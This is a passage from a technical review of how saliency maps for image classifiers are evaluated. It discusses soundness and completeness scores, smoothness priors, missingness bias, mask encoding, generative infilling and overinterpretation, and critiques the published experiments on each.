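| None | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Upsampling only | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
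| TV only | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

"Grey" and "random-image" in this table refer to what fills the hidden pixels during the test, not during the search as in the Imagenette comparison. Switching from grey to random images lowers every completeness score and raises every soundness score, so scores from tests with different replacements can't be compared.

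Using both TV and upsampling lowers completeness by about a quarter on the grey test and a third on the other. Soundness rises by much more, but the loss would matter to a designer who needs the mask to account for the network's full confidence. Most of the soundness gain comes from TV, and adding upsampling raises it by only 0.05 or 0.03, depending on the test.

These figures also come from an easier test, which considers only the network's two most probable labels and sets ε₂ to 0.1. A mask for the hundredth label could be far more misleading without affecting the result. A CIFAR-10 experiment that takes the worst label shows how much this can matter. Soundness can't fall below 0.1 when ε₂ is 0.1, because g can't exceed 1. Without TV, average soundness was 0.10, so for nearly every photograph the search could bring some wrong label close to certainty. A TV weight of 0.01 raised the average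 to 0.11, and a weight of 0.1 raised it to 0.19, by which point completeness had fallen from 0.99 to 0.80. The frog mask also came from a search with a TV penalty. TV makes false proofs harder to find, but on this dataset it doesn't come close to ruling them out.

### Why a run of pixels is harder to misuse

To show that the benefit extends beyond photographs, Gupta and colleagues prove a theorem about a linear classifier with two labels. The classifier outputs "yes" if the contributions of its inputs sum to more than zero and "no" if they sum to less. A mask keeps some inputs and sets the rest to zero, and it counts as a proof of whichever label the classifier then outputs.

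The six pixels from the earlier sections contribute 3, −1, 2, 0.5, −2 and 1. They add up to 3.5, so the answer is yes. But a mask that keeps only pixels 2 and 5 totals −3, which would count as a proof of no. Without a limit on the mask, the method can justify either answer, so its proof of yes is not convincing.

If the mask must be an unbroken run of five pixels, there are only two possible masks, with totals of 2.5 and 0.5, and both prove the answer is yes. The table gives the lowest total for each mask size.

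| Number of pixels kept | Lowest total, any shape | Lowest total, unbroken run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Requiring the mask's pixels to form a run weakens the false proofs of two, three and four pixels but doesn't remove them. At five pixels there are no false proofs, even without that requirement. In this small example, the size of the mask determines whether false proofs exist.

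With many inputs, size alone is not enough. Take a 224 by 224 image in which 55% of the pixels support yes, 45% support no, and all contribute equally strongly. Someone free to choose any pixels can collect the 45% and add slightly fewer supporting ones, so false proofs exist for every size up to nearly 90% of the image. This is where the theorem helps. It assumes that the designer first shuffles the inputs into a random order, and then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

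- some run of length L₁ proves the right answer, if L₁ is at least of the order of log(1/δ) ÷ γ²
- no run of length L₂ proves the wrong answer, if L₂ is at least of the order of log(d/δ) ÷ γ²

where d is the number of inputs and γ is the margin, the amount by which the total favours the right answer when the weights and the inputs each have length 1.

After shuffling, a run is a random sample of the contributions. The chance that its average has a different sign from the average of all the contributions shrinks exponentially as γ² × L grows. There are at most d runs of a given length, so multiplying that chance by d bounds the probability that any of them has the wrong sign. In the 55% example, γ is 0.1, and a standard bound for random samples with δ = 0.01 gives a length of about 3,100 pixels, or 6% of the image. The theorem allows individual contributions to be up to a hundred times larger,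 and for those the same calculation requires runs longer than the whole image.

### Is it the smoothness that helps?

In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object, so the evidence against the predicted label may form a compact region. If the six contributions were in the order 3, 2, 1, 0.5, −1, −2, the group with the lowest total at every size would be an unbroken run, and the smoothness constraint would achieve nothing. The shuffle in Gupta and colleagues' theorem avoids this case by destroying the spatial arrangement that makes a smoothness prior seem natural for images.

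Once the inputs are in random order, a run has no special status either. The proof requires only that the permitted masks are large, few in number, and chosen without looking at the contributions. A designer could get the same guarantee by drawing 50,000 scattered sets of 3,100 pixels at random and fixing that list in advance. The theorem is a good argument for restricting the family of masks, but not for preferring smooth ones.

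The experiments leave more room for TV to have a special role. If TV only made the search harder, it should worsen the mask for the right label about as much as the masks for wrong ones. On Imagenette, it hardly worsened the right label's mask. We would expect this if the network's evidence for its answer usually lies in compact regions while false proofs depend on scattered pixels. But finding a mask for the right label is also easier, since the network already favours that label and almost any large part of the image will do. Even a random map, made without any search, gets a completeness of 0.38.

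A control experiment could separate these explanations. The default search learns 3,136 values, each controlling roughly a 4 by 4 block of pixels. The experiment would instead assign each value to 16 pixels scattered over the image, remove the TV penalty, and compare the two versions at equal completeness. If soundness were the same, the small number of values would explain it. The published experiments compare only two limits, upsampling and TV, both of which favour smooth masks.

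### Soundness without effort

A map can score well on soundness without using the network. The random map scores 0.69, higher than Fong and Vedaldi's method and both versions of Gupta and colleagues' own search with a weakened smoothness prior, because a random ordering of pixels rarely produces convincing evidence for a wrong label. A blob placed at the centre of every image scores 0.71. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient does use the network, but it reaches 0.80 with no mask search or smoothness prior.

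A method can get a high soundness score even more easily by returning the same mask for every label. Phang, Park and Geras's network does this because it doesn't take a label as input, and its soundness equals the best in the table. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method return the predicted label's mask for all labels, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall. Completeness held steady because, under the formula, labels with a probability below 0.01 can't reduce it, and many photographs have only one label above that threshold.

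They call this "cheating" and check for it by measuring the worst completeness among labels other than the predicted one, on photographs where the second most probable label has a probability of at least 0.01. Methods that reuse one mask do badly on this check. The check is useful, but it covers only labels to which the network gives an appreciable probability. If a label has a probability of 0.00001, a method that never searches for a mask still gets full credit for not finding one.

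A soundness score can be high because no permitted mask makes the rejected label look convincing, or because such masks exist but the program didn't find them. Only the first reason makes the mask for the right label more trustworthy. A prior should get credit for the masks it excludes, and testing this requires searching the masks it allows as thoroughly as possible. A random map fails this test because it has no family of permitted masks to search.

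Correct masks for low-probability labels can also get low soundness scores. For example, a photograph might show an elephant and a zebra, with network scores before the softmax of 5 for "elephant" and 3 for "zebra". If these are the only two classes, "zebra" has a probability of 12%. A mask that hides the elephant and lowers its score to 1 raises the probability of "zebra" to 88%. For this one mask, the formula gives a soundness of 0.14, even though the mask shows the zebra and the network does respond to it.

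Gupta and colleagues present such photographs as a strength of their method, which finds separate masks for the elephant and the zebra, whereas Phang, Park and Geras's masks are identical and include both animals. Gupta and colleagues limit the definition to images with one label and leave the extension to several as an open question. The desk example may already need that extension. If the photograph shows a computer on a desk, a mask that reveals the computer and hides the desk could legitimately raise the probability of "desktop computer" from 0.13 to 0.29. The frog is a much better example, because a network that gives "frog" a probability of 0.00001 in a picture of a bird has presumably detected no frog.

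Neither score penalises a map merely for marking pixels that have no effect on the network. Gupta and colleagues accept this, recommend using other checks alongside theirs, and warn against treating a good result as proof that a method is safe for high-risk uses.

### Another meaning of the same words

*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also scores maps by soundness and completeness, but defines both differently, without involving a rejected label. Soundness is the share of the map's total weight that falls on features the model uses, and completeness is the share of the model's predictive information that the marked features contain.

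The two definitions of soundness can rank the same priors in opposite orders. In the six-pixel example, the roughness penalty changed the best mask from pixels 1, 3, 4 and 6 to pixels 1 to 4, one of which counts against the class. If only supporting pixels count as predictive and every kept pixel has equal weight, adding the penalty lowers soundness by Li and colleagues' definition from 1 to 0.75. It raises Gupta and colleagues' ratio, applied to the raw scores of the two masks, from 3.5 ÷ 6.5 = 0.54 to 3.5 ÷ 4.5 = 0.78. Anyone who calls a saliency method "sound" therefore has to specify which definition they are using.

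Li and colleagues criticise tests that add or remove pixels in order of importance because these tests use only the ranking. Two maps that give the same three features values of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 1.1, 100 get identical results, although the second presents one feature as overwhelmingly important. The criticism also applies to Gupta and colleagues' scores, including the masked score g.

Another of their experiments supports judging priors without a known right region. They added class-identifying watermarks to CIFAR-100 images, squares in one dataset and stripes in another. They then wrote two simple rules for making maps, each of which exploited the shape of one kind of watermark. The rules scored 0.92 and 0.93 on the datasets they were made for, but did poorly when swapped. The rule for squares also did worst of four methods on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. A prior can therefore score well on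 this kind of test by matching the shape the experimenter chose. Soundness at least avoids that problem, because it compares the masks with the network's own probabilities.

### Searching for the false proof separately

Gupta and colleagues use one search for both jobs, so anything that weakens the search also weakens the test. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) uses a separate search for each. A classifier called Arthur classifies inputs from selected features alone. Merlin selects features meant to lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana looks for features that lead it to the wrong one. Morgana, the adversary, thus replaces the smoothness prior used in the mask search.

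The main theorem applies when Merlin fails or Morgana succeeds on only a small share of the data points, even with the best possible Morgana. Removing a small part of the data then leaves a set on which Merlin's features determine the class completely. This conclusion is stronger than a high masked score allows because it is about the features themselves.

An example shows why some data must be removed. Suppose 100 photographs of one class each show a different fruit, and a single photograph of the other class shows all 100. Merlin can use fruit to signal the first class, and Morgana can exploit this only in the one crowded photograph, so nearly every photograph is classified correctly. Yet each fruit appears once in each class, so it doesn't indicate the class by itself. If the crowded photograph is removed, every fruit identifies the first class. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which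 builds on the same framework, warns that such lopsided data can let uninformative features achieve both high completeness and high soundness.

For large inputs, nobody can search exhaustively for the best Morgana, so the practical guarantees also depend on her relative success rate. This compares how often she finds a convincing feature for the wrong class with how often Merlin finds one for the right class, counting only cases where such a feature exists. A random selector would do badly on this measure instead of getting credit for failing to find convincing features. Designers of mask searches could run a similar test by planting a region known to produce a wrong label and checking whether the search finds it. Until they measure this, a high soundness score for a saliency method may reflect either a good prior or a weak search.

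## Does a high score on a masked image show that the visible pixels caused it?

Completeness and soundness both depend on the class score of a masked image, as do most of the searches and tests described so far. The visible pixels may not have caused a high score, because the network also receives whatever fills the hidden part, along with a boundary of a kind that was rare in its training photographs. The fill may contain evidence for the class, the network may respond to the shape of the hole, or the position of the mask may reveal the class.

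### Evidence in the replacement

The simplest example of a replacement that adds evidence is Dabkowski and Gal's green paint, which may count as grass. Black can also add evidence. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) report in *What You See is What You Classify* that a classifier gives relatively high scores to all its classes when the input is completely black.

A replacement can also leave evidence behind. Dabkowski and Gal warn that blur does little to pictures with few fine details, such as seashores and mountains. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much evidence survives. They outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, replaced it in four ways, and ran the edited images through Inception-v3, a convolutional network that classified 92.3% of the originals correctly. It still classified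 26.4% of the edited images correctly when blur replaced the bird, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated background and 4.4% with noise.

These percentages don't rank the replacements by how well they remove a bird. The habitat around the bird remains in every version and may be legitimate evidence for the right answer, while noise may lower the score by disrupting the network's response to the rest of the picture. The result for blur is the most worrying because so many mask searches use blur. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photographs as strongly as Fong and Vedaldi's method does, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32.

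A preservation mask that scores 0.9 over a blurred background is weaker evidence that the visible pixels caused the score if the blurred background scores 0.32 by itself. If even a fully blurred image keeps a high score, a deletion search that must bring the score down to chance will keep adding pixels until the map covers the whole image. Running the network once on the fully blurred image would reveal both problems.

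### Filling the hole with generated content

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, try to remove the problem by changing the question. They ask what the classifier would answer, on average, if the hidden region were unknown and could contain anything plausible given the visible part:

score of the visible part = average of the class probability over plausible contents of the hidden part

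Nobody can list the plausible contents of the masked region, so a generative model produces them. The main version of this method uses an inpainter, a network trained to fill holes in photographs.

An inpainter has to know which pixels are missing, and a mask value of 0.4 doesn't settle that. Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, therefore learns for each pixel a probability of being kept. In each round, the program draws a batch of all-or-nothing masks from these probabilities, fills the holes, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. The preservation version minimises

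average of −log-odds of the class + λ × number of pixels kept

where the log-odds are log(p) − log(1 − p) for a class probability p. (The printed formula penalises the dropped pixels instead, which would make keeping everything the best answer.) The learned probabilities are the saliency map. The search takes 300 rounds and about a minute per image on one graphics processor.

To find out whether the generated content or the new search produced the results, Chang and colleagues varied both on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives Dabkowski and Gal's crop-based score (lower is better).

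| Replacement | Fong and Vedaldi's search | FIDO |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.097 | 0.763 |
| Random colour and noise | 0.912 | 0.784 |
| Generated content | 0.535 to 1.426 | −0.092 |

The range in the last row comes from eight cut-offs for turning the older method's continuous mask into a hole. Generated content helps a great deal, but only with a search that suits it. This result is good evidence because the crop contains no replacement content.

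Chang and colleagues also measured how much of each map fell outside the labelled object, as a sign of artifacts, and FIDO with the inpainter had the least. This measure is weaker because it also penalises maps for marking context that the classifier uses. In a photograph of a tench, for example, their own map marks the net around the fish, which they interpret as such context.

FIDO still needed smoothness priors when it filled masked regions with generated content. It normally learns a 56 by 56 map with a small total variation (TV) penalty. Without the penalty, maps made with the inpainter needed less upsampling than those made with a constant colour, but they still had some small artifacts outside the objects.

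The generator also has its own prior, which is much harder to state than "blur by 10 pixels". Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be only as good as the generator's model of photographs, and they expect better generators to help, but some of the difficulty would remain even with a perfect generator. Suppose a certain beak always occurs with a certain kind of foot, and the classifier uses only the beak. If the mask keeps the foot and hides the beak, a perfect generator draws the right beak and the score stays high. A preservation search therefore can't distinguish the beak from the foot, although the classifier ignores feet. In a deletion search, hiding only the beak doesn't lower the score, because the generator redraws it from the foot.

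This result correctly answers Chang and colleagues' question, because the foot does carry the information, but it is wrong about which pixels the network used. Filling the masked pixels with a constant grey would identify the beak in this example, but could cause the other errors associated with grey.

### A disagreement about which search to use

Chang and colleagues chose preservation because their deletion maps had more artifacts. A deletion search can succeed by raising the score of any of the 999 other classes, so artifacts can satisfy it in more ways than they can satisfy a preservation search, which has to keep the score of one particular class high.

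Agarwal and Nguyen, using the same inpainter, recommend deletion. The inpainter had learned to fill a hole from its surroundings, and when they hid the bird, it produced a plausible empty scene. But when they kept only the bird and had the inpainter fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. Such an image may score highly for the bird's class partly because of the feathers that the inpainter added.

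Their own search drops the area penalty, the TV penalty and the jitter from Fong and Vedaldi's method. It starts with the whole image visible and hides two cells of a 28 by 28 grid per round, choosing those with the largest gradient, until the class probability reaches chance. On ImageNet, boxes drawn from the maps missed the labelled object in 29.35% of cases for Fong and Vedaldi's method, 27.9% for FIDO, 24.40% for the new search with blur and 24.03% for the new search with the inpainter.

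Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that deletion suits inpainters better. But their method differs from FIDO in several other ways, and nearly all of its advantage on this test was already present with blur. The inpainter helped more on the deletion test, where it improved the score from 0.153 to 0.131; Fong and Vedaldi's method scored 0.165. That test sets pixels to zero, so it doesn't inherently favour generated content. The pasted feathers are a convincing reason to distrust this inpainter for preservation, but they don't answer Chang and colleagues' objection to deletion.

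### When the network responds to the hole

The pixels that replace a masked region can change a network's output even if they contain no evidence for the class. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a network gives "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowers it to 0.391. Greying out scattered regions of the background, with the car still in view, lowers it to 0.003. If these drops measured importance, the background would matter more than the car.

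Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. They divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. With half the squares blacked out at random, the model gave many photographs the same few labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing.

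Agarwal and Nguyen also found the effect with grey and irregular patches, so it doesn't depend on the crossword-like grid of black squares. They examined 100,000 altered images produced by LIME, which hides random groups of regions and estimates each region's importance from the changes in the score. About 20.5% of the images were labelled "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). With generated content in the same holes, the labels were spread almost evenly.

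Lost evidence can't explain why the network labels so many different photographs as puzzles. Jain and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the squares missing at random, and its predictions then changed much less often when they removed squares. Because the architecture and the black filling were the same, much of the original instability came from the network not having been trained on images with missing squares.

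The bias can make a map nearly arbitrary. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours, the regions it ranked most important agreed between colours hardly more than random regions would. They also blacked out the top regions from four maps, one of them random, and ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate for all four.

Missingness bias is a bigger problem for deletion than for preservation. In a deletion search, a hole that makes the network predict "maze" seems to have removed the evidence for the original class, wherever the hole lies. In a preservation search, the same effect lowers the score of the class being preserved, unless that class is one like "maze", so a mask that keeps "flatworm" at 0.9 does so despite the hole. The preservation map may still be distorted, because the search may keep extra pixels only to break up an outline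 that suggests another class. A smooth mask with a single blurred hole looks much less like a puzzle than scattered squares do, but neither experiment measured how often such masks push a network towards unrelated labels.

### Removing patches from a transformer

Jain and colleagues remove the masked parts of the image instead of filling them in. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides its filters over a complete grid, so every position needs a value. A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so the program can delete the tokens for the hidden patches and run the network on the rest.

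With this change, the transformer ViT-S usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and when it didn't, the new label was usually related to the old one. Retraining it with missing patches made little difference. Jain and colleagues then removed the regions that LIME ranked highest. The transformer's predictions changed fastest when the ranking came from its own map, and next fastest when it came from the map of an identical network trained from a different random start. Removing regions according to a random map changed few predictions.

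These results are much better than ResNet-50's, but the main comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method. The maps also agree perfectly across replacement colours, but only because this removal method doesn't use a replacement colour.

Dropping tokens imposes a prior as well. A 224 by 224 image divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 196 tokens, so the mask has 196 cells and can't mark anything smaller than a patch. Each token is either present or absent, so a search by gradient descent can't use values in between without another technique, such as FIDO's random masks. The remaining tokens still encode their positions, so the network can in principle detect where tokens are missing.

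### When the position of the mask gives the answer

Suppose two networks train together on photographs of cats and dogs. The first receives the whole photograph and selects a small region to show. The second receives only that region and classifies the animal as a cat or a dog. The first network could learn to show the top left corner for every cat and the bottom right corner for every dog. Both corners contain only grass, but the second network can learn this code and classify every photograph correctly.

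The masked score is then perfect, but the visible pixels did not cause it. The first network has classified the photograph and passed on the result through the mask's position, a failure known as encoding. The usual priors don't prevent this. The corner is small and compact, and a block there has only half as many edges inside the picture as the same block in the middle, so TV penalises it less. Even a small mask can encode many classes. One visible patch out of 196 can distinguish 196 classes, and two patches can form 19,110 pairs, far more than ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

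A mask can convey a class through a code only if the classifier has learned that code. A frozen classifier, whose weights stay fixed while the masks are learned, has not been trained to connect the top left corner with cats. This protects all the mask methods in the earlier sections that explain an existing classifier, but only partly, because the puzzles show that a frozen network already associates some patterns of holes with some classes. A mask's outline may also reveal the class. Agarwal and Nguyen point out that the shape of a bird stays visible when grey, blur or noise fills it, and a bird-shaped window might likewise suggest a bird whatever shows through it.

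The danger is greater when the classifier trains on masked images, the obvious remedy for missingness bias, and it depends on how the training masks are chosen. Jain and colleagues removed squares at random, so the positions of the holes carried no information about the class and learning a code could not help the network. If the training masks come from a network that has already processed the whole photograph, their positions can reveal the class. The Merlin-Arthur framework also trains its classifier on selected features, but its adversary, Morgana, could defeat the corner code by showing the top left corner of a dog photograph.

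### A trained masker with area bounds

Stalder and colleagues' method shows how much a frozen classifier protects against and what it leaves open. Like Dabkowski and Gal, they train a masking network for each classifier, but theirs returns a separate mask for every class in one pass. During training, the program merges the masks for the classes in the photograph into one target mask and all the others into a non-target mask. The objective adds up

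- the classifier's error on the photograph when only the target region is visible
- a penalty if the classifier is confident about any class when that region is black
- the average values of both merged masks, plus a penalty for breaking the area bounds
- the TV of both merged masks

with weights that the designer sets.

The bounds adapt the sorted-mask comparison from extremal perturbations. The designer sets a minimum and a maximum area instead of a single target. For a mask of ten pixels with a minimum of two and a maximum of five, the two largest values should be 1 and the five smallest should be 0. The bounds don't constrain the other three, so objects of different sizes can have masks of different sizes. A penalty on the average mask value still reduces the area, so the final size still depends on the penalty's weight.

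Stalder and colleagues tested whether the masks were specific to a class by applying masks for other classes to photographs containing one class. The table shows the average probability that VGG-16, choosing among 20 classes, assigned to "cat" on photographs of cats.

| Masks from | No mask | "Cat" mask | "Dog" mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 72.8% | 60.6% | 6.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.8% | 43.7% | 9.0% |
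| Dabkowski and Gal's objective | 72.8% | 72.6% | 59.2% |

(The last row uses Dabkowski and Gal's objective with Stalder and colleagues' architecture, because the original masking network couldn't handle several classes at once.)

With the "dog" mask, the classifier's score is close to 5%, which is what a uniform guess would give each class. This shows that the mask hides the cat, but an empty mask would do the same, and the training objective pushes masks for absent classes towards empty. The "cat" result is more informative because a frozen network still recognises most of the cats on an unfamiliar black background.

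A high score doesn't show that the masking network found what VGG-16 uses, because the training relies on the dataset's labels instead of the classifier's predictions. Stalder and colleagues defend this as a way to get useful masks when the classifier misses an object, and assume that the classifier performs very well on the training images. In one photograph without a bottle, VGG-16 gave "bottle" a probability of over 60% and the masking network marked a region for it, which suggests that the masking network follows the classifier's mistakes. But when the strongest mask and the classifier's top class disagree, the map shows what the masking network recognises, and Stalder and colleagues suggest that this network may have learned to detect the object better than the classifier.

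A further control would separate the effect of the visible pixels from that of the mask's outline. It would place the mask made for a photograph of a cat over a photograph without a cat, then run the classifier again. If "cat" still scores highly, the shape or position of the mask is responsible. Stalder and colleagues' test can't detect this because it exchanges masks between classes on the same photograph.

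They also propose retraining the classifier on a mixture of original photographs and photographs masked by the masking network, to make it depend less on backgrounds. That may work, but it would remove the protection that comes from keeping the classifier frozen. The shapes and positions of the masks would depend on the class, so the classifier could learn to predict the class from the masks.

### Testing the masking rule along with the map

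Because the replacement can change the result so much, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM* (Adversarial Information Masking), argue that any test of saliency maps should also test its own masking rule. Their method first makes an adversarial copy of the image by changing every pixel, within a fixed limit, to increase the network's error. The limit is just large enough to bring accuracy down to about chance. The method then copies these altered values into the original image, starting with either the pixels that the saliency map ranks highest or those it ranks lowest. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. This masking adds no blacked-out areas or invented content, and it needs no generator.

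Hsieh and colleagues compared this rule with setting pixels to zero and with interpolating from neighbouring pixels. They checked each rule in two ways. For a random map, the two orders should lower accuracy equally. Saliency methods should also rank similarly by performance in both orders, and they measured this similarity with a correlation between −1 and 1.

| Masking rule | Random map: share of accuracy lost | Random map: gap between the orders | Agreement of rankings on ImageNet |
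|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.76 | −0.001 | −0.62 to −0.31 |
| Interpolation | 0.54 | 0.022 | 0.76 to 0.82 |
| Adversarial values | 0.53 | 0.000 | 0.49 to 0.61 |

The first two columns of results are averages over three image collections and three convolutional networks, and the last column gives the range over those networks. The share of accuracy lost is the average loss over the steps of the test, as a fraction of the loss when the rule replaces the whole image.

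The gap between the orders is a poor check on images. If a map ranks pixels at random, its top tenth and bottom tenth are both random tenths of the image, so masking either one should lower accuracy equally on average, however biased the masking rule is. Zeroing passes this check easily, even though zeroing random pixels quickly destroys most of the accuracy. The gap doesn't reflect this rapid loss, which is what missingness bias would produce.

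The agreement between rankings is more informative. On ImageNet, zeroing gave negative correlations for all three networks, so the saliency methods that looked best when pixels were zeroed in one order tended to look worst in the other. This is a strong reason against ranking methods by zeroing pixels in a single order, as many deletion tests do. But it doesn't establish that adversarial values are the best alternative, since interpolation did better on ImageNet. Across all nine combinations of image collection and network, adversarial values gave the highest agreement in five and interpolation in four. Hsieh and colleagues also caution that a consistent rule can still be biased, since interpolation, for example, leaves some of the evidence in place.

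They tested gradient and class activation maps, but no method that searches for a mask. Such methods might do badly on AIM because it favours maps that mark where adversarial changes do the most harm, and Fong and Vedaldi introduced smoothness, blur and jitter to keep their search away from such changes.

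## Are scattered masks errors of the search or facts about the model?

Smoothness priors make saliency maps readable, but they may also hide something true about the model. Without them, a mask search often returns scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person. Dabkowski and Gal suppress such masks as artifacts, but Fong and Vedaldi, as well as Gupta and colleagues, accept that an artifact may still show how the network behaves. If the network does classify photographs from scattered pixels, a smooth mask hides that defect.

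In the six-pixel example, the scatter is a fact about the model, because the two strongest pixels aren't neighbours. Smoothing can also move a map away from the evidence. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) reports that maps made without smoothing look like noise, but that with strong smoothing, the map for a photograph of a dog shrank to one spot in a corner of the picture, with its peak in front of the dog's nose. This is probably because a spot in a corner has lower total variation.

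### Hiding pixels one at a time

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed a search with no smoothness prior in *What made you do this?* It looks for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class score at or above a threshold when average values replace all the others. The procedure, called backward selection, works as follows:

1. Start with every pixel visible. Try hiding each one, and permanently hide the one whose loss leaves the highest score.
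2. Repeat until every pixel is hidden, and record the order. The search continues even after the score drops below the threshold, because it may recover later.
3. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The restored pixels are the first subset.
4. Set that subset aside and repeat the search on the remaining pixels, until together they no longer reach the threshold.

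With the six pixels and a threshold of 3.5, the search hides pixels 5, 2, 4, 6, 3 and 1 in that order. Restoring pixel 1 gives a score of 3, and restoring pixel 3 raises it to 5, so these two form the first subset. The other four add up to −1.5, which is below the threshold, so the search ends.

The network's score is guaranteed to reach the threshold on each subset, and hiding any one of the subset's pixels would bring the score below it. A smaller subset may still exist, because the search tests only a few of the possible combinations.

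This search doesn't always return scattered pixels. Carter and colleagues applied it to two networks that recognise handwritten digits about equally well. For the convolutional network, the subsets for the digit 4 were mostly connected strokes covering a small part of the digit. For the simpler network, which had no convolutions, the subsets were pixels spread over the whole digit. The search and the images were the same, so the difference must come from the networks. For networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA, the subsets were short continuous sequences resembling the known binding patterns, although nothing in the search favoured continuity.

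### Accurate answers from 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They say a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to a person. On CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks needed on average only 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or about 25 out of 1,024, to remain 99% confident. These pixels looked like random dots.

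Full backward selection on a single ImageNet image would take about 4 billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient to rank the pixels and hid 100 at a time. Inception-v3 needed 9.1% of the image on average to remain 90% confident. For a pizza, the remaining pixels followed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky.

They then kept only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image and 10% in each ImageNet image, and measured accuracy on the test images. They also trained new networks on these pixels alone.

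| Network and dataset | Original network, full images | Original network, selected pixels | New network, selected pixels | New network, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 45.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

Four people classified 100 of the CIFAR-10 images. They were right 19.2% of the time when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% on full images. The network can classify images from the selected pixels, but people can't do so reliably.

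Carter and colleagues conclude from the new networks' accuracy that the selected pixels are real statistical patterns in the datasets. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the selection used the original network's answer for the whole image. The choice of pixels could therefore reveal that answer to the new networks, as with the grass corners that distinguished cats from dogs. Random pixels can't control for this, since their positions carry no information about the class.

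Their own results suggest that the pixel selection passed on the original network's answers. A ResNet20 trained on full images reached 92.5% accuracy, but one trained on the pixels selected for a ResNet18 reached 94.9%, almost exactly the ResNet18's accuracy. It is hard to see how else a network could do better with a twentieth of the image. Also, a second ResNet18, trained on full images from a different random start, was only 25.8% accurate on the first one's selected pixels. If the pixels showed a pattern that networks generally learn from CIFAR-10, the second ResNet18 should have recognised it more often.

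A control experiment would assign each image a random label, select pixels for that label, and train a new network on the selected pixels. If the network could predict the random labels of new images from their selected pixels, high accuracy would show only that the choice of pixels encodes the label.

The ImageNet figures are also less striking because a new Inception-v3 reached 64.5% from a random tenth of the pixels, only 7 points less than from the selected tenth. A random tenth still shows the whole scene coarsely, so a network can learn to classify from few pixels without depending on anything strange.

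### The search chooses among many subsets

Even if a subset is sufficient, the network may not depend on it when the rest of the photograph is visible. On CIFAR-10, the pixels kept for ResNet20 were concentrated along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues traced this to the rule for breaking ties when hiding either of two pixels left the same score. When they broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. The gradient-based version of the search again tended to keep pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10.

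They reply that every subset passes the same check, so the maps correctly show what is sufficient. That is true, but it undermines their claim that the border pixels found on ImageNet show that models rely heavily on backgrounds, because the version of the search that found those pixels also favoured edges on CIFAR-10.

The size of the subset also depends on the method. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) uses a search that hides combinations of large blocks, divides the successful ones into smaller blocks and repeats this from 20 random starting partitions. It then adds the highest-ranked pixels until the network returns its original label. For Inception-v3, this took 24% of the image on average, with no minimum confidence required. Carter and colleagues' search needed 9% and kept the confidence at 90%. Carter and colleagues used images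 that the network classified confidently, and the two versions of Inception-v3 may have had different weights, but the gap is large enough to suggest that pixel-by-pixel selection finds subsets that a block-based search misses.

The subsets become recognisable when the pieces are even larger. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) divided photographs into segments and found that a single eye or ear was often sufficient for ResNet-101 to predict "Egyptian cat". Each photograph contained several such views. Removing them had no consistent effect on the prediction, which is further evidence that a sufficient region need not be necessary.

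*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) presents the most direct objection to overinterpretation. It applied the gradient-based search to vision transformers using randomly chosen labels. For every image and label tried, the search found a sparse set of pixels that gave the wrong label a confidence above 90%. If a photograph contains a sufficient subset for almost any class, the subset for the predicted class can't by itself explain why the network predicted that class. The published examples cover only four images with five labels each, but they are consistent with the frog mask that Gupta and colleagues found in a photograph of a bird.

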